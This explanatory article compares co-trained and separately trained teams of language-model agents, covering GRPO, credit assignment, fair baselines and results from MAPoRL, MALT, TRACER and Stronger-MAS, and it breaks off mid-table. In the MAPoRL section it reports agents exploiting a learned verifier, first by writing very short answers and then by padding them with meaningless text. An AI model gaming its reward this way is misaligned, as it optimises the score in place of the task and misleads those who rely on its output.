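# Training language-model agents together or combining separately trained ones: the measured gains

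## What is compared and how a fair comparison is built

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A multi-agent system runs several such models, or several copies of one, on a single task. One copy may draft a plan that another carries out, or three copies may answer a question while a fourth chooses among the answers. The *workflow* is the fixed procedure that sets which agent acts when, what it sees and whose output is the final answer. An agent's *role* is its part in the workflow. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), commercial products such as OpenAI's Codex app and Anthropic's Claude Code already run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 the public documents on both left unclear whether coordination itself was a target of training.

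A *composed team* consists of models that were trained separately and are joined only by prompts and a workflow. In a *co-trained team*, the developer runs the whole team during training and uses the results to update the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of two or more members. Co-training takes more compute, since every training example needs a full run of the team. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the difference between the co-trained team's score and a baseline score, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. The experiments come mainly from academic groups, date from 2025 and 2026, and use models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

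### Reinforcement learning on a single model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at problems. The trainer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result, and the model writes several attempts. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An optimiser then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. The process repeats with new problems. It is called *solo training* when one model answers alone and receives the reward for its own answer.

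A model can improve greatly when trained alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training a team will also produce some gain of this kind, whether or not the members learn anything about each other.

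The optimiser needs a number for each attempt that says how hard to push and in which direction. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward and pushes according to the surprise. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and most of the team experiments build on it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores them, and gives answer $i$ the *advantage*

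$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Take a group of four answers of which only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. The right answer gets $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx -0.58$. Every token of an answer receives that answer's number, the decisive step and the filler alike. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference model.)

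If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a question with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, about 32% of the time when $p=0.25$ and $G=4$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Dividing by the spread is disputed because it shifts weight towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and some variants only subtract the mean.

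### What changes in a team

A team of agents usually receives a single shared reward at the end of a task. Working out what each agent contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*. A model trained alone already faces a version of this problem, because one score must be divided across the parts of a long answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that in a team the trainer must also divide the credit across agents.

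A made-up group of four runs shows how bad this can get. A planner writes a plan and a solver works from it.

- Run 1: sound plan, right answer.
- Run 2: faulty plan, which the solver ignores, right answer.
- Run 3: sound plan, arithmetic slip by the solver, wrong answer.
- Run 4: faulty plan, wrong answer.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training therefore reinforces one sound plan and discourages the other, and does the same with the two faulty plans, so this group gives the planner no net signal about which kind of plan is better. Over many groups, the planner will learn to favor sound plans if they help at all, but slowly. A member that does little can also share the reward its partner earned, which is called *free-riding*.

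One remedy, used by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *The Trace Is the State*, is to go back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitute a different one, and let the rest of the team finish. In a two-agent chain, the resulting ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking that takes more computation, compared with 0.29 for a trained predictor of value. Across five training runs, the team trained with this signal scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics test than one trained with MAGRPO, which gives every member the team's score. Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's collection attach a signal to single messages, and only Chen and colleagues' method estimates what a different message would have led to. Most published results on co-training therefore rest on a crude signal, and a disappointing result may reflect the training rule more than the idea of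 training agents together.

Rewarding each agent separately can lower the team's total score. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAGRPO, gives a small example. Two agents each choose A or B. The team scores 10 if both choose A, 7 if they differ, and 0 if both choose B. Suppose the designer splits the 10 evenly, but splits the 7 by giving 6 to the agent that chose B and 1 to the other. An agent whose partner chooses A then does better with B (6 instead of 5), so the pair settles on a total of 7. A different split would have avoided this, but a safe one gets harder to find as the number of agents and turns grows. Some training rules mix a team reward with individual ones.

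A team also takes away the fixed surroundings that a solo learner enjoys. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts this in a formula, which for a team of two comes to

$$W(y\mid x,u)=\sum_{v}\pi(v)\,T(y\mid x,u,v).$$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $y$ is a possible next one, $u$ is the agent's own output and $v$ is its partner's. $T$ is the task's fixed rule for what follows from both outputs, and $\pi(v)$ is the probability that the partner, given what it sees, produces $v$. $W$ is the environment as the agent experiences it. Training the partner changes $\pi$, and therefore $W$, even if the task and the agent stay the same. This is called *non-stationarity*.

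Suppose (the numbers are again made up) that terse plans lead to a right answer 40% of the time and detailed plans 60%, so the planner learns to write detailed plans. Then the solver gets better at filling gaps, and terse plans reach 70%. Terse plans are now the better choice, but the planner has learned from earlier runs to write detailed ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) concludes that the usual formal guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold. The two agents can be tightly coupled in practice. In an example from *COSAC* (2026), the planner's choice of tool nudges the executor towards follow-ups that suit that tool.

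The same coupling is also the best reason to expect gains from co-training. For example, a planner and a solver that learn together could develop a habit in which the planner marks doubtful steps with a question mark and the solver rechecks them. This is a *convention*, a way of acting or signalling that works only because the partner has learned the matching response. A model trained alone has no opportunity to develop one.

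The last complication is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which makes sense only if all the answers in the group respond to the same prompt. Otherwise, it may reward an answer for having had an easier starting point. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a team breaks this condition almost at once. In a loop between a coder and a tester, the two roles have different instructions, and the coder's second prompt contains its first program and the tester's first tests. Eight runs of the team on one problem thus produce eight different second-turn prompts. The trainer can either pool the answers despite their different prompts or treat each answer as a group of one, in which case its reward equals the group mean and its advantage is zero. Zhao and colleagues' version of GRPO, AT-GRPO, instead samples several answers to the same prompt for each agent at each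 turn.

### The ladder of conditions

A full experiment would score six set-ups on the same problems. The scores below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | What training has done | Invented score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | Nothing for this task | 40 |
| One solo-trained model | Trained one model on its own answers | 55 |
| Untrained team | Nothing; the base model fills every role | 48 |
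| Same-structure control | Trained models alone, then put them into every role | 60 |
| One member trained among frozen partners | Updated one member from team runs; the others took part unchanged | 62 |
| Co-trained team | Updated all members from team runs | 65 |

The co-trained team beats the single untrained model by 25 points. The workflow accounts for 8 of them, since the untrained team already scores 48 against the single model's 40. Training the members separately adds another 12, raising the score to 60. Only the remaining 5 points are evidence that training the members together did something that training them apart could not. The frozen-partner condition shows that 2 of these 5 points come from fitting one member to fixed partners and 3 from training the partners too.

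Many experiments omit the same-structure control. In this example, they would compare the co-trained team with either the untrained team, for a gain of 17 points, or the solo-trained model, for a gain of 10. Either paper could truthfully report that "multi-agent training" won, but the first gain includes the effect of solo training, and the second includes what the workflow adds to a solo-trained model. Against the control, the same co-trained team gains only 5 points. Omitting the control can also hide a loss. If the co-trained team had scored 58, it would still have beaten the untrained team by 10 points and the solo-trained model by 3, but it would have lost to the control by 2.

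The shares for the workflow and for solo training depend on the order in which they are added. If solo training is added first, it accounts for 15 points and the workflow for 5, because a better model makes fewer mistakes for a second opinion to fix. The remainder is 5 points in either order, which is one reason to care about it more than the other two.

The control cannot separate learning a role from adapting to a particular partner within that remainder. A model trained alone to solve problems has had no practice at checking another model's solution. If the co-trained team does better, its checker may have adapted to this particular solver, or it may just have learned to check. Training each model alone on its own role, where the role can be trained alone, is a stricter control. The frozen-partner condition also helps, because it gives one member practice in its role while ruling out mutual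 adaptation.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues lacks a pair of solo-trained models to compare with its co-trained pair. Two models of 3 billion parameters write Python functions together, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function. On a set of problems chosen because they split well, the co-trained pair passed 71.2% of the tests in a single turn, against 40.1% for the same pair untrained and 66.7% for a single 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the figures were 61.6% for the co-trained pair, 42.5% for the untrained pair and 65.6% for the single model. Co-training therefore raised the pair's score by 31 points on the first set and 19 on HumanEval, but the co-trained pair scored 4.5 points above the single model on the first set and 4 points below it on HumanEval. Without a solo-trained pair,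 we can't tell how much of the 31-point gain required joint training. Helper and main functions written by untrained models often fail to fit together. I think co-training could fix this, but a few hundred rounds of solo training in each role might fix much of it too.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, did run the same-structure control, on three workflows.

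### Other sources of a gap

Even with every condition in place, the two sides may differ in more than training, most often in how much text they generate at test time. A team that makes four calls generates roughly four times as much text as a single call, and extra attempts help a lone model too. When Guo and colleagues let their trained model answer repeatedly and took the most common answer, its AIME accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no second agent and no further training. A single answer is therefore a weak baseline for a team. A fairer baseline gets the same number of calls or, better, the same number of tokens, since three short calls can use fewer tokens than one long one.

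Unequal access to tools is a starker case. If one team member can execute code and the lone model cannot, the comparison measures the value of executing code. In the multi-turn version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, the co-trained pair receives error reports from a program that runs its code, while the fine-tuned single model answers once without them. Those reports account for part of the pair's 75.0% on the selected problems.

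A fair comparison also has to account for the number of trained weights. A co-trained team may use a *shared policy*, one set of weights for all roles, or *per-role policies*, a separate set for each. Two per-role policies have twice as many trainable weights as one solo model of the same size. Liu and colleagues therefore compared two 3-billion-parameter models with one 7-billion-parameter model, which roughly matches total size but introduces a different base model. Training effort is harder to equalise because each team run yields several outputs to learn from. Zeng and colleagues gave their teams and solo models the same nominal number of training steps, but state that tokens, calls, parameters and computing time were not equal.

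Two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed can end up a few points apart, because the seed determines such things as the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. Chen and colleagues trained with five seeds, while Zeng and colleagues used one per configuration. Single runs can still provide evidence for a large difference, or for a pattern that recurs over many configurations, but a gap of two points between two single runs means little.

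The test set also adds noise. A year's AIME has 30 problems, from two papers of 15, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error of the score is about 9 points; on the 1,412 mathematics problems that Zeng and colleagues used, it is 1.3. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues report 13.3% on the 2024 AIME for the untrained team (four problems) and 16.7% for one version of the co-trained team (five problems). Choosing the best point in a training run by its score on the test problems inflates the result with some luck, and the inflation is largest for the side whose scores fluctuate most.

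### Role swap and partner swap

Scores alone do not reveal what the members of a co-trained team have learned. Two tests look inside, and they answer different questions.

A *role swap* puts each trained member into the other's role, so the planner's weights now solve and the solver's weights now plan. It requires a separate policy for each role, since a shared policy leaves nothing to swap. If the score falls, say from 65 to 20, the two sets of weights have become specialised. If it stays near 65, they are interchangeable, and the apparent division of labour comes from the prompts. A large drop does not show that the members depend on *each other*, because two specialists trained separately would also fail the test. The drop may also have a shallow cause, such as output format. A model that has learned to output only code will fail in a role that must return a list of moves, even if it could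 otherwise do the task.

A *partner swap*, known as cross-play in the older literature on multi-agent learning, keeps each member in its role but changes its partners. The planner from one training run works with the solver from another run, or with a model from another developer. Suppose two teams, trained with the same recipe from different seeds, each score 65. If the mixed pairs also score about 65, the members have learned skills that any competent partner can use. If the mixed pairs score 45, each team has developed its own conventions and loses part of its advantage when a member is replaced.

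Swapping in a partner trained with the same recipe gives the cleanest test, because the old and new partners are equally strong. If the new partner is another developer's model, the score may fall or rise only because that model is worse or better at the task. Pairing the same model with a solo-trained planner controls for this. If that pair scores 60 and the co-trained planner scores only 50 with the same solver, co-training has made the planner work less well with unfamiliar partners, regardless of its effect on the original team.

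## Debate and review teams: MAPoRL and MALT

Some of the first attempts to train language models as a team used debate and review. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. In a review team, one model drafts a solution, another criticises it and a third rewrites it. In late 2024 and early 2025, two groups trained the members of such teams on the results of whole runs, and both reported gains. Neither group ran the same-structure control, but later work on debate gives some idea of what that control would have shown.

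### How MAPoRL trains a debate

In *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), each agent first answers the question on its own. In every later turn, each agent receives the question and all the earlier answers, then writes a new answer. The majority answer after the last turn is the team's answer.

The reward comes from a *verifier*, a copy of the base model with an extra output layer that estimates the probability that an answer is right. Park and colleagues trained it on the base model's solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones for each question. It classified 91% of answers correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 92% on ANLI, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. A verifier gives finer scores than a program that returns 0 or 1, but models can learn to exploit it. The agents first learned to write very short answers.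 When Park and colleagues imposed a minimum length, the agents on ANLI padded their answers with meaningless text, and stopping this required a further check on the reasoning.

The simplest reward would be the verifier's score for the agent's current answer. MAPoRL's *influence-aware* reward also counts the answers that follow. With $A$ agents and $T$ turns, agent $a$ receives for its answer in turn $t$

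$$R_{t,a}=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}}\left(v_{t,a}+\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}v_{k,j}\right),$$

where $v_{k,j}$ is the verifier's score for agent $j$'s answer in turn $k$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns. Take two agents in the second of three turns, with $\gamma=1$ and invented scores. One answer scores only 0.2 but contains a useful idea, and the next two answers score 0.9 and 0.7. Its reward is $(0.2+0.8)/2=0.5$. A more plausible answer that scores 0.6, but leads both agents to answers scoring 0.3, receives 0.45. An appendix also describes simpler rewards that ignore the other agents' later answers, and its list of settings refers to one of these, so it is unclear which results depend on the influence-aware version.

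Park and colleagues also tried two kinds of bonus. Revision bonuses reward an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one and penalize it for the reverse, with amounts that depend on whether the majority was right. Persuasion bonuses reward an agent when the majority moves to the right answer after the agent has spoken, and penalize it when the majority moves away from that answer. An agent whose own answer was wrong can still earn a persuasion bonus, since a wrong answer may contain a helpful step.

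Only the revision bonus for cases with a correct majority had a clear effect. When Park and colleagues raised it, agents abandoned a correct answer shared by the majority in 2.7% of cases instead of 5.3%, but they did not adopt correct majority answers any more often (21.9% against 22.9%). The other bonuses changed the balance of good and bad moves by less than 0.3 percentage points. The paper reports an improvement from rewarding agents that depart from a wrong majority, but recomputing the result from the printed counts gives a tiny decline.

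### A game about when to collaborate

*MAPoRL* uses a small game to make a theoretical case for joint training. Two agents play for two turns. In each turn, an agent either acts alone for a reward $R_{\text{ind}}$ or collaborates for a lower reward $R_{\text{col}}$. Acting alone represents giving a conventional answer, and collaborating represents offering a partial idea that is less likely to be right immediately. If both agents collaborate in the first turn, each receives a larger reward $R_{\text{syn}}$ in the second.

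Suppose the partner collaborates with probability $\pi$. Acting alone twice pays $2R_{\text{ind}}$. Collaborating in the first turn pays $R_{\text{col}}+\pi R_{\text{syn}}+(1-\pi)R_{\text{ind}}$, because an agent whose partner did not join in does best to act alone afterwards. Collaboration is therefore worthwhile when

$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\;\ge\;R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}.$$

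Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 in each of two rounds if it acts alone. If it collaborates in the first round, it gets 0.3, then 1 in the second round if its partner also collaborated and 0.5 otherwise. The agent gives up 0.2 for a chance to gain 0.5, so it should collaborate if its partner does so at least 40% of the time. If the partner collaborates 30% of the time, collaborating yields an expected total of $0.3+0.3+0.35=0.95$, compared with 1 for acting alone. At 60%, the expected total from collaborating rises to 1.1. An agent that trains with an uncooperative partner therefore learns to act alone, even though two collaborating agents would get 1.3 each.

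When both agents learn, with a little randomness in their choices that shrinks towards zero, they settle on collaboration if $R_{\text{syn}}>3R_{\text{ind}}-2R_{\text{col}}$. (The main text of *MAPoRL* swaps two terms in this condition; the proof has the version given here.) In the example the right-hand side is 0.9, so they collaborate. But the condition is equivalent to the threshold for $\pi$ being below one half, so a single learner whose partner chooses by coin toss would collaborate in exactly the same cases. The two-turn game shows that an agent learns bad habits from a bad partner, but not that both agents must learn together.

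Joint learning has a larger advantage in longer games. Park and colleagues computed the best strategies for games of 10 and 20 turns in which success requires many collaborative moves. When an agent's partner followed a fixed policy of collaborating 50% to 70% of the time, the agent mostly acted alone. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated far more from the first turn. These runs used no language models, and the fixed partner did not respond to the agent's moves. In a debate, even an untrained partner reads the other answers and may respond to a good idea in them, so the game probably understates what a single learner could achieve.

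### What the trained debaters gained

The main experiment used Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Park and colleagues trained two agents and tested teams of three, in both cases over three turns. Each agent had its own small set of extra weights for each turn. Training began at the second turn, so it covered only answers the agents wrote after reading other answers.

Untrained teams did not benefit from more discussion. Their accuracy on GSM8K went from 67.7% in the first turn to 68.8% and then 64.0%, and on ANLI from 48.2% to 48.6% and then 46.8%. This was despite the fact that they could write answers twice as long as the trained agents could. The trained teams improved over the turns on both tasks. Pairs built from different base models, Phi-3-mini with either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3-8B, also benefited from training.

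To test whether the agents had simply become better at mathematics, Park and colleagues gave them questions with no discussion. The untrained model scored 60.9% on GSM8K, and the models trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4% and 61.1%. ANLI scores changed just as little. The gain therefore comes from how the agents use the discussion. This does not show that they had to learn together, because training one agent to revise its answers alongside frozen partners could also leave its scores without discussion unchanged.

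The skill also carried over between tasks. Agents trained on ANLI reached 72.0% on GSM8K in the third turn, against 64.0% for untrained agents, and agents trained on GSM8K reached 50.7% on ANLI, against 46.8%. Each gap is partly due to the untrained teams getting worse in the third turn. If they stopped after the second, the gaps would be 3.2 and 2.1 points. One standard error on these test sets is about 1.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

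What the agents learned is less clear. The prompt for later turns includes the verifier's score for every answer and describes the scores as generally reliable. An agent could do well by learning to copy the highest-scoring answer, and that habit would transfer easily between tasks. *MAPoRL* does not report the obvious baseline, which is to let the verifier pick the best first-turn answer with no discussion. Copying cannot explain every correct answer, since in one published example all three first answers are wrong and all three trained agents then get the problem right, but this is a single chosen example.

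Training the model to imitate good discussions made it less accurate. Park and colleagues collected 12,800 discussions among untrained agents, kept the best 1,280 and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. The fine-tuned team's accuracy on GSM8K was 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, about 11 points below the untrained team in both.

### The missing solo-trained debaters

Park and colleagues conclude that training models individually is not enough to make them collaborate effectively. But neither the main experiments nor the appendices test solo-trained language models in the debate. Their evidence is the game, the computed toy runs and the failure of imitation. The imitation result compares two ways of learning from team discussions, so it provides little evidence about models trained outside a team.

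A year later, *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the missing control. Three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were each trained alone on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then five copies of each model held a single round of debate. Compared with a vote over the five first answers, the debate changed average accuracy by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6 points. Solo training had improved the models' own answers but had not taught them to use each other's.

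The reason may be that debate often amounts to voting. If one of three answers is right and an agent picks among them at random, it will be right a third of the time, which was the agents' average accuracy before the discussion. Discussion raises an agent's expected accuracy only if the agent picks the right answer more often than it would at random. A model trained only on bare questions has had no practice at choosing among other agents' answers.

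*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a single model to debate using its own answers. During training, the model answers a question several times, a program selects two of the answers (in the better version, one for each of the two most common results), and the model answers again after seeing both. Each answer earns a reward only for its own correctness, not for helping a later one. Five copies of a model trained this way gained between 1.7 and 4.9 points from debating. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a final score of 61.6%, compared with 53.6% after solo training.

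This supports half of the claim in *MAPoRL*. Ordinary solo training does not prepare a model for debate, but a single model can prepare by reading its own conflicting answers. The comparison is weaker because the extra answers give the self-debate model more training per question, and because that model also became better at answering alone. Most of the benefit from discussion came from small contest sets. On 500 problems from the larger MATH collection, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 points from debating.

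In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared their own team with solo-trained models placed in every role. Their team has three generators, trained alone, and three critics, trained on the finished generators' answers. A critic gets the highest reward when it is right and the generators are wrong. All the models start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. Across five mathematics tests, the team scored 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for an untrained team with the same structure. DeepScaleR, a model trained alone on much more data, scored 44.3% when copies of it filled all six roles.

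DeepScaleR's training had updated all of its weights, whereas the debate team had trained only small adapters (sets of added weights). Pulici and colleagues therefore retrained DeepScaleR and another strong solo model, STILL-3, with adapters. Teams using the retrained models scored 40.5% and 41.3%, and the gap between 41.3% and the role-trained team's 41.9% is within the noise. Role-specific training had at most a small advantage over solo training at a similar budget, and more solo training easily outweighed it. Because the generators were already fixed when the critics trained, the experiment measures the effect of practicing criticism but doesn't show what adapting to each other would add.

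### MALT: passing credit back through a review team

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed sequence in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier criticises it and a refiner writes the final answer. This verifier is a member of the team and writes comments, whereas MAPoRL's verifier supplies scores. All three agents in MALT started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different prompts.

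The method handles the credit problem by branching. For each training question, the generator writes three solutions, the verifier writes three critiques of each solution, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique, for 27 in total. A program marks the final answers right or wrong. The value of a critique is the share of right answers among the three that follow it, and the value of a solution is the share among the nine that follow from it. Suppose the three critiques of one solution lead to three, two and zero right answers. The critiques then have values of 1, 0.67 and 0, and the solution has a value of 5/9, or about 0.56. Anything above 0.5 counts as good, so the solution and its first two critiques become good examples and the third critique becomes a bad one. A chance mistake by the refiner matters less than it would in a single run, because each critique is scored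 on three final answers instead of one.

Motwani and colleagues then fine-tuned each role on its good examples. They also trained the verifier and refiner with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. All the training took place in one round on data from the untrained team, so the verifier was trained on the untrained generator's solutions and first received the trained generator's solutions at test time. The team is co-trained because all three sets of weights learn from whole team runs, but the models could not adapt to each other's improvements.

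The tests were two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Set-up | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, one answer | 84.25 | 74.50 | 49.50 |
| Untrained team, one pass | 84.75 | 77.50 | 51.75 |
| MALT team, one pass | 83.50 | 77.50 | 52.25 |
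| Untrained team, vote over three passes | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |
| Team fine-tuned on good examples only, vote over three passes | 86.75 | 76.00 | 53.75 |
| MALT team, vote over three passes | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |

MALT's headline result was a 15.66% relative improvement on MATH, from 49.50% to 57.25%, but this compares nine model calls with one. Against the untrained team with the same vote, MALT led by 3.75 points on MATH, 3.5 on GSM8K and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA. Without the vote, it was half a point ahead on MATH, level on CommonsenseQA and behind on GSM8K. Motwani and colleagues attribute the loss of the lead to occasional hallucinations by the trained models, which voting filters out.

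These leads are similar in size to the noise. Each score is an average over four random subsets of the test questions, with standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points. The gain was clearer on a harder variant of GSM8K that adds a clause to every problem, where the MALT team scored 84.75% and the untrained team using the same vote scored 75.25%.

Fine-tuning the team only on good examples added almost nothing, which shows that the bad examples mattered. This comparison cannot separate joint from solo training, because the examples come from the same team runs. Another result suggests that training a single role can produce much of the gain. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the base model, DPO on the generator alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.75% to 68.75%, while the full MALT team reached 71.00% in one pass and 74.50% with the vote.

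Motwani and colleagues also put an untrained model back into one role at a time. With an untrained verifier between a trained generator and a trained refiner, GSM8K accuracy fell to 85.75%, slightly below the 87.00% of three untrained models. With an untrained refiner, it was 86.25%. If each member's training were useful by itself, a team with two trained members should beat a team with none. Perhaps the trained refiner had come to rely on the trained verifier's style of critique. The subsets are so noisy that a proper partner swap is still needed to test this.

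### TRACER's rerun of the early methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, reran MAPoRL and MAGRPO, the training rule used in the two-model coding experiment, and compared them with solo training, untrained baselines and their own method, also called TRACER. All training used GSM8K and the same two base models. In TRACER, a proposer answers and a reviewer judges the answer right or wrong. Each earns a reward for its own correctness, and each has a small controller that decides whether it speaks or passes. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test.

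| Method | Calls per question | Phi-3-mini (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 1 | 82.5 | 91.6 |
| One untrained model, vote over ten answers | 10 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Untrained debate | 6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| One solo-trained model (GRPO) | 1 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| MAPoRL | 4 | 84.2 | 83.9 |
| MAGRPO | 4 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| TRACER | about 3 | 88.0 | 89.0 |

Both older methods scored below one solo-trained model that answered once. On Phi-3-mini, MAPoRL used about 1,770 tokens per question, compared with about 280 for the solo-trained model. MAPoRL did no better than an untrained debate with the same base model. On the harder MATH problems, MAPoRL with Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.0%, against 47.8% for the solo-trained model. MAPoRL scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but the solo-trained models scored below 10% on it, when guessing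 would give 25%. Unusable answer formats are a more likely explanation for those low scores than a lack of scientific knowledge.

The methods shared a training set, but the conditions were unequal. MAGRPO could write only 64 tokens per answer during training, which is very little for a worked solution. Agents in the MAPoRL rerun saw only their partners' final answers, whereas the original method showed them full solutions with verifier scores, so they had much less to discuss. The untrained single model had eight worked examples in its prompt, while the trained Qwen models were told to answer in at most two short sentences. This difference may explain why every trained method on Qwen2.5-7B fell below the untrained model. The results are good evidence that the early gains do not survive a change of recipe, but we can't infer much from them about how well MAPoRL or MAGRPO would do at their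 best.

TRACER's gain from training depended heavily on the base model. Training added 3.5 points to the untrained team's 84.5% on Phi-3-mini, but only 0.5 points to its 88.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. When Li and colleagues updated the weights of only the proposer or only the reviewer, accuracy on Phi-3-mini dropped to 77%, well below the untrained team, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop. MALT showed a similar but smaller effect when it lost one trained member. The drops could mean that a trained proposer and a trained reviewer depend on each other. They could also mean that the training is unstable, which can't be ruled out because Li and colleagues report only one score per setting. They did not test solo-trained models in the two roles, which would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

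## Role-specific agents in planning, coding and mathematics: Stronger-MAS

In *Stronger-MAS* (ICLR 2026), Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of agents with different jobs, such as writing a program and writing tests for it, whereas the members of a debate all do the same job. They also ran the same-structure control on one task, finding a path across a grid. Working together, two separately trained models solved 16% of the problems, and two models trained as a pair solved 96%. That gap is many times larger than any in the debate experiments.

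### The three pairs

The main experiments use Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, in workflows of up to four turns.

In coding tasks, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test case, which consists of an input and the expected output. Neither sees the other's work at first. The workflow then runs the program on the test input. If the program's output differs from the expected output, both agents see the mismatch, and each has to decide whether its own work or its partner's is wrong. They revise until the program passes or they reach the turn limit.

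In mathematics, a reasoner solves the problem in words while a tool user writes a Python program that prints the answer. If the two answers disagree, each agent sees the other's attempt and tries again.

In the planning and game tasks, a tool-user agent writes code that prints a list of moves, then a planner agent reads the code and its output and gives the final moves. The tasks are Plan-Path (crossing a 10×10 grid with obstacles), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets on a 6×6 grid) and 4×4 Sudoku.

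In the single-model baseline, a coder, reasoner or planner works alone, without a tool user. This is a large handicap on Plan-Path, because a short standard program finds the shortest path every time, while a model without that program has to trace the route in text.

### How AT-GRPO trains a pair

AT-GRPO keeps each comparison within a single prompt by branching at every step:

1. An agent writes four candidate outputs to the same prompt.
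2. A program scores the four, and each candidate's advantage is its score relative to the group.
3. The workflow carries out the highest-scoring candidate. The other three serve only as training data.
4. The next agent writes four candidates from the resulting situation, and so on until the task is solved or four turns have passed.

The trainer then updates each role's model on that role's groups, or updates a single shared model on all of them. Keeping only one branch at each turn limits the number of outputs. Two agents that each sample four outputs per turn over four turns write 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 outputs, whereas following four joint outputs from every point would take 680.

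The choice in step 3 relies on reference answers, which are available only during training. At test time each agent writes a single output that its partner must use, so the agents receive better outputs from their partners in training than at test time. Zhao and colleagues prove that the greedy choice is optimal if a candidate with a higher immediate score never has a lower chance of eventual success. Sokoban can violate this condition, because pushing a box onto the nearest target may block another box's path.

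The score for agent $i$ in turn $t$ adds a team reward to a reward for the agent's own role:

$$r_{t,i}=\alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}}+r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}},\qquad \alpha=1.$$

In coding, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's role reward is mostly that same share, plus small amounts for code that compiles and runs. The tester's role reward depends mainly on whether a known correct program passes its test. On Plan-Path, the planner gets most of its role reward for a move that lies on a shortest path, and the tool user gets most of its role reward for moves that do not lead away from the goal.

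The tester probably learns little from the team reward. Suppose the current program passes 60% of the reference tests, and the tester writes two valid tests and two faulty ones, with role rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The team reward adds 0.6 to each, because the choice of test does not change the program already written, and subtracting the group's mean removes that 0.6. The tester then learns only from its role reward, in situations the team has produced, and a frozen coder might produce those situations just as well.

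The detailed hints in the rewards made little difference, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only final success and correct formatting, accuracy fell from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path and from 96% to 93% on Sokoban, but stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku.

### The Plan-Path control and the role swap

All the scores in this table come from the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Plan-Path.

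| Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One untrained model | 5 |
| The two solo-trained models, each tested alone | 11 and 14.5 |
| Untrained team | 10 |
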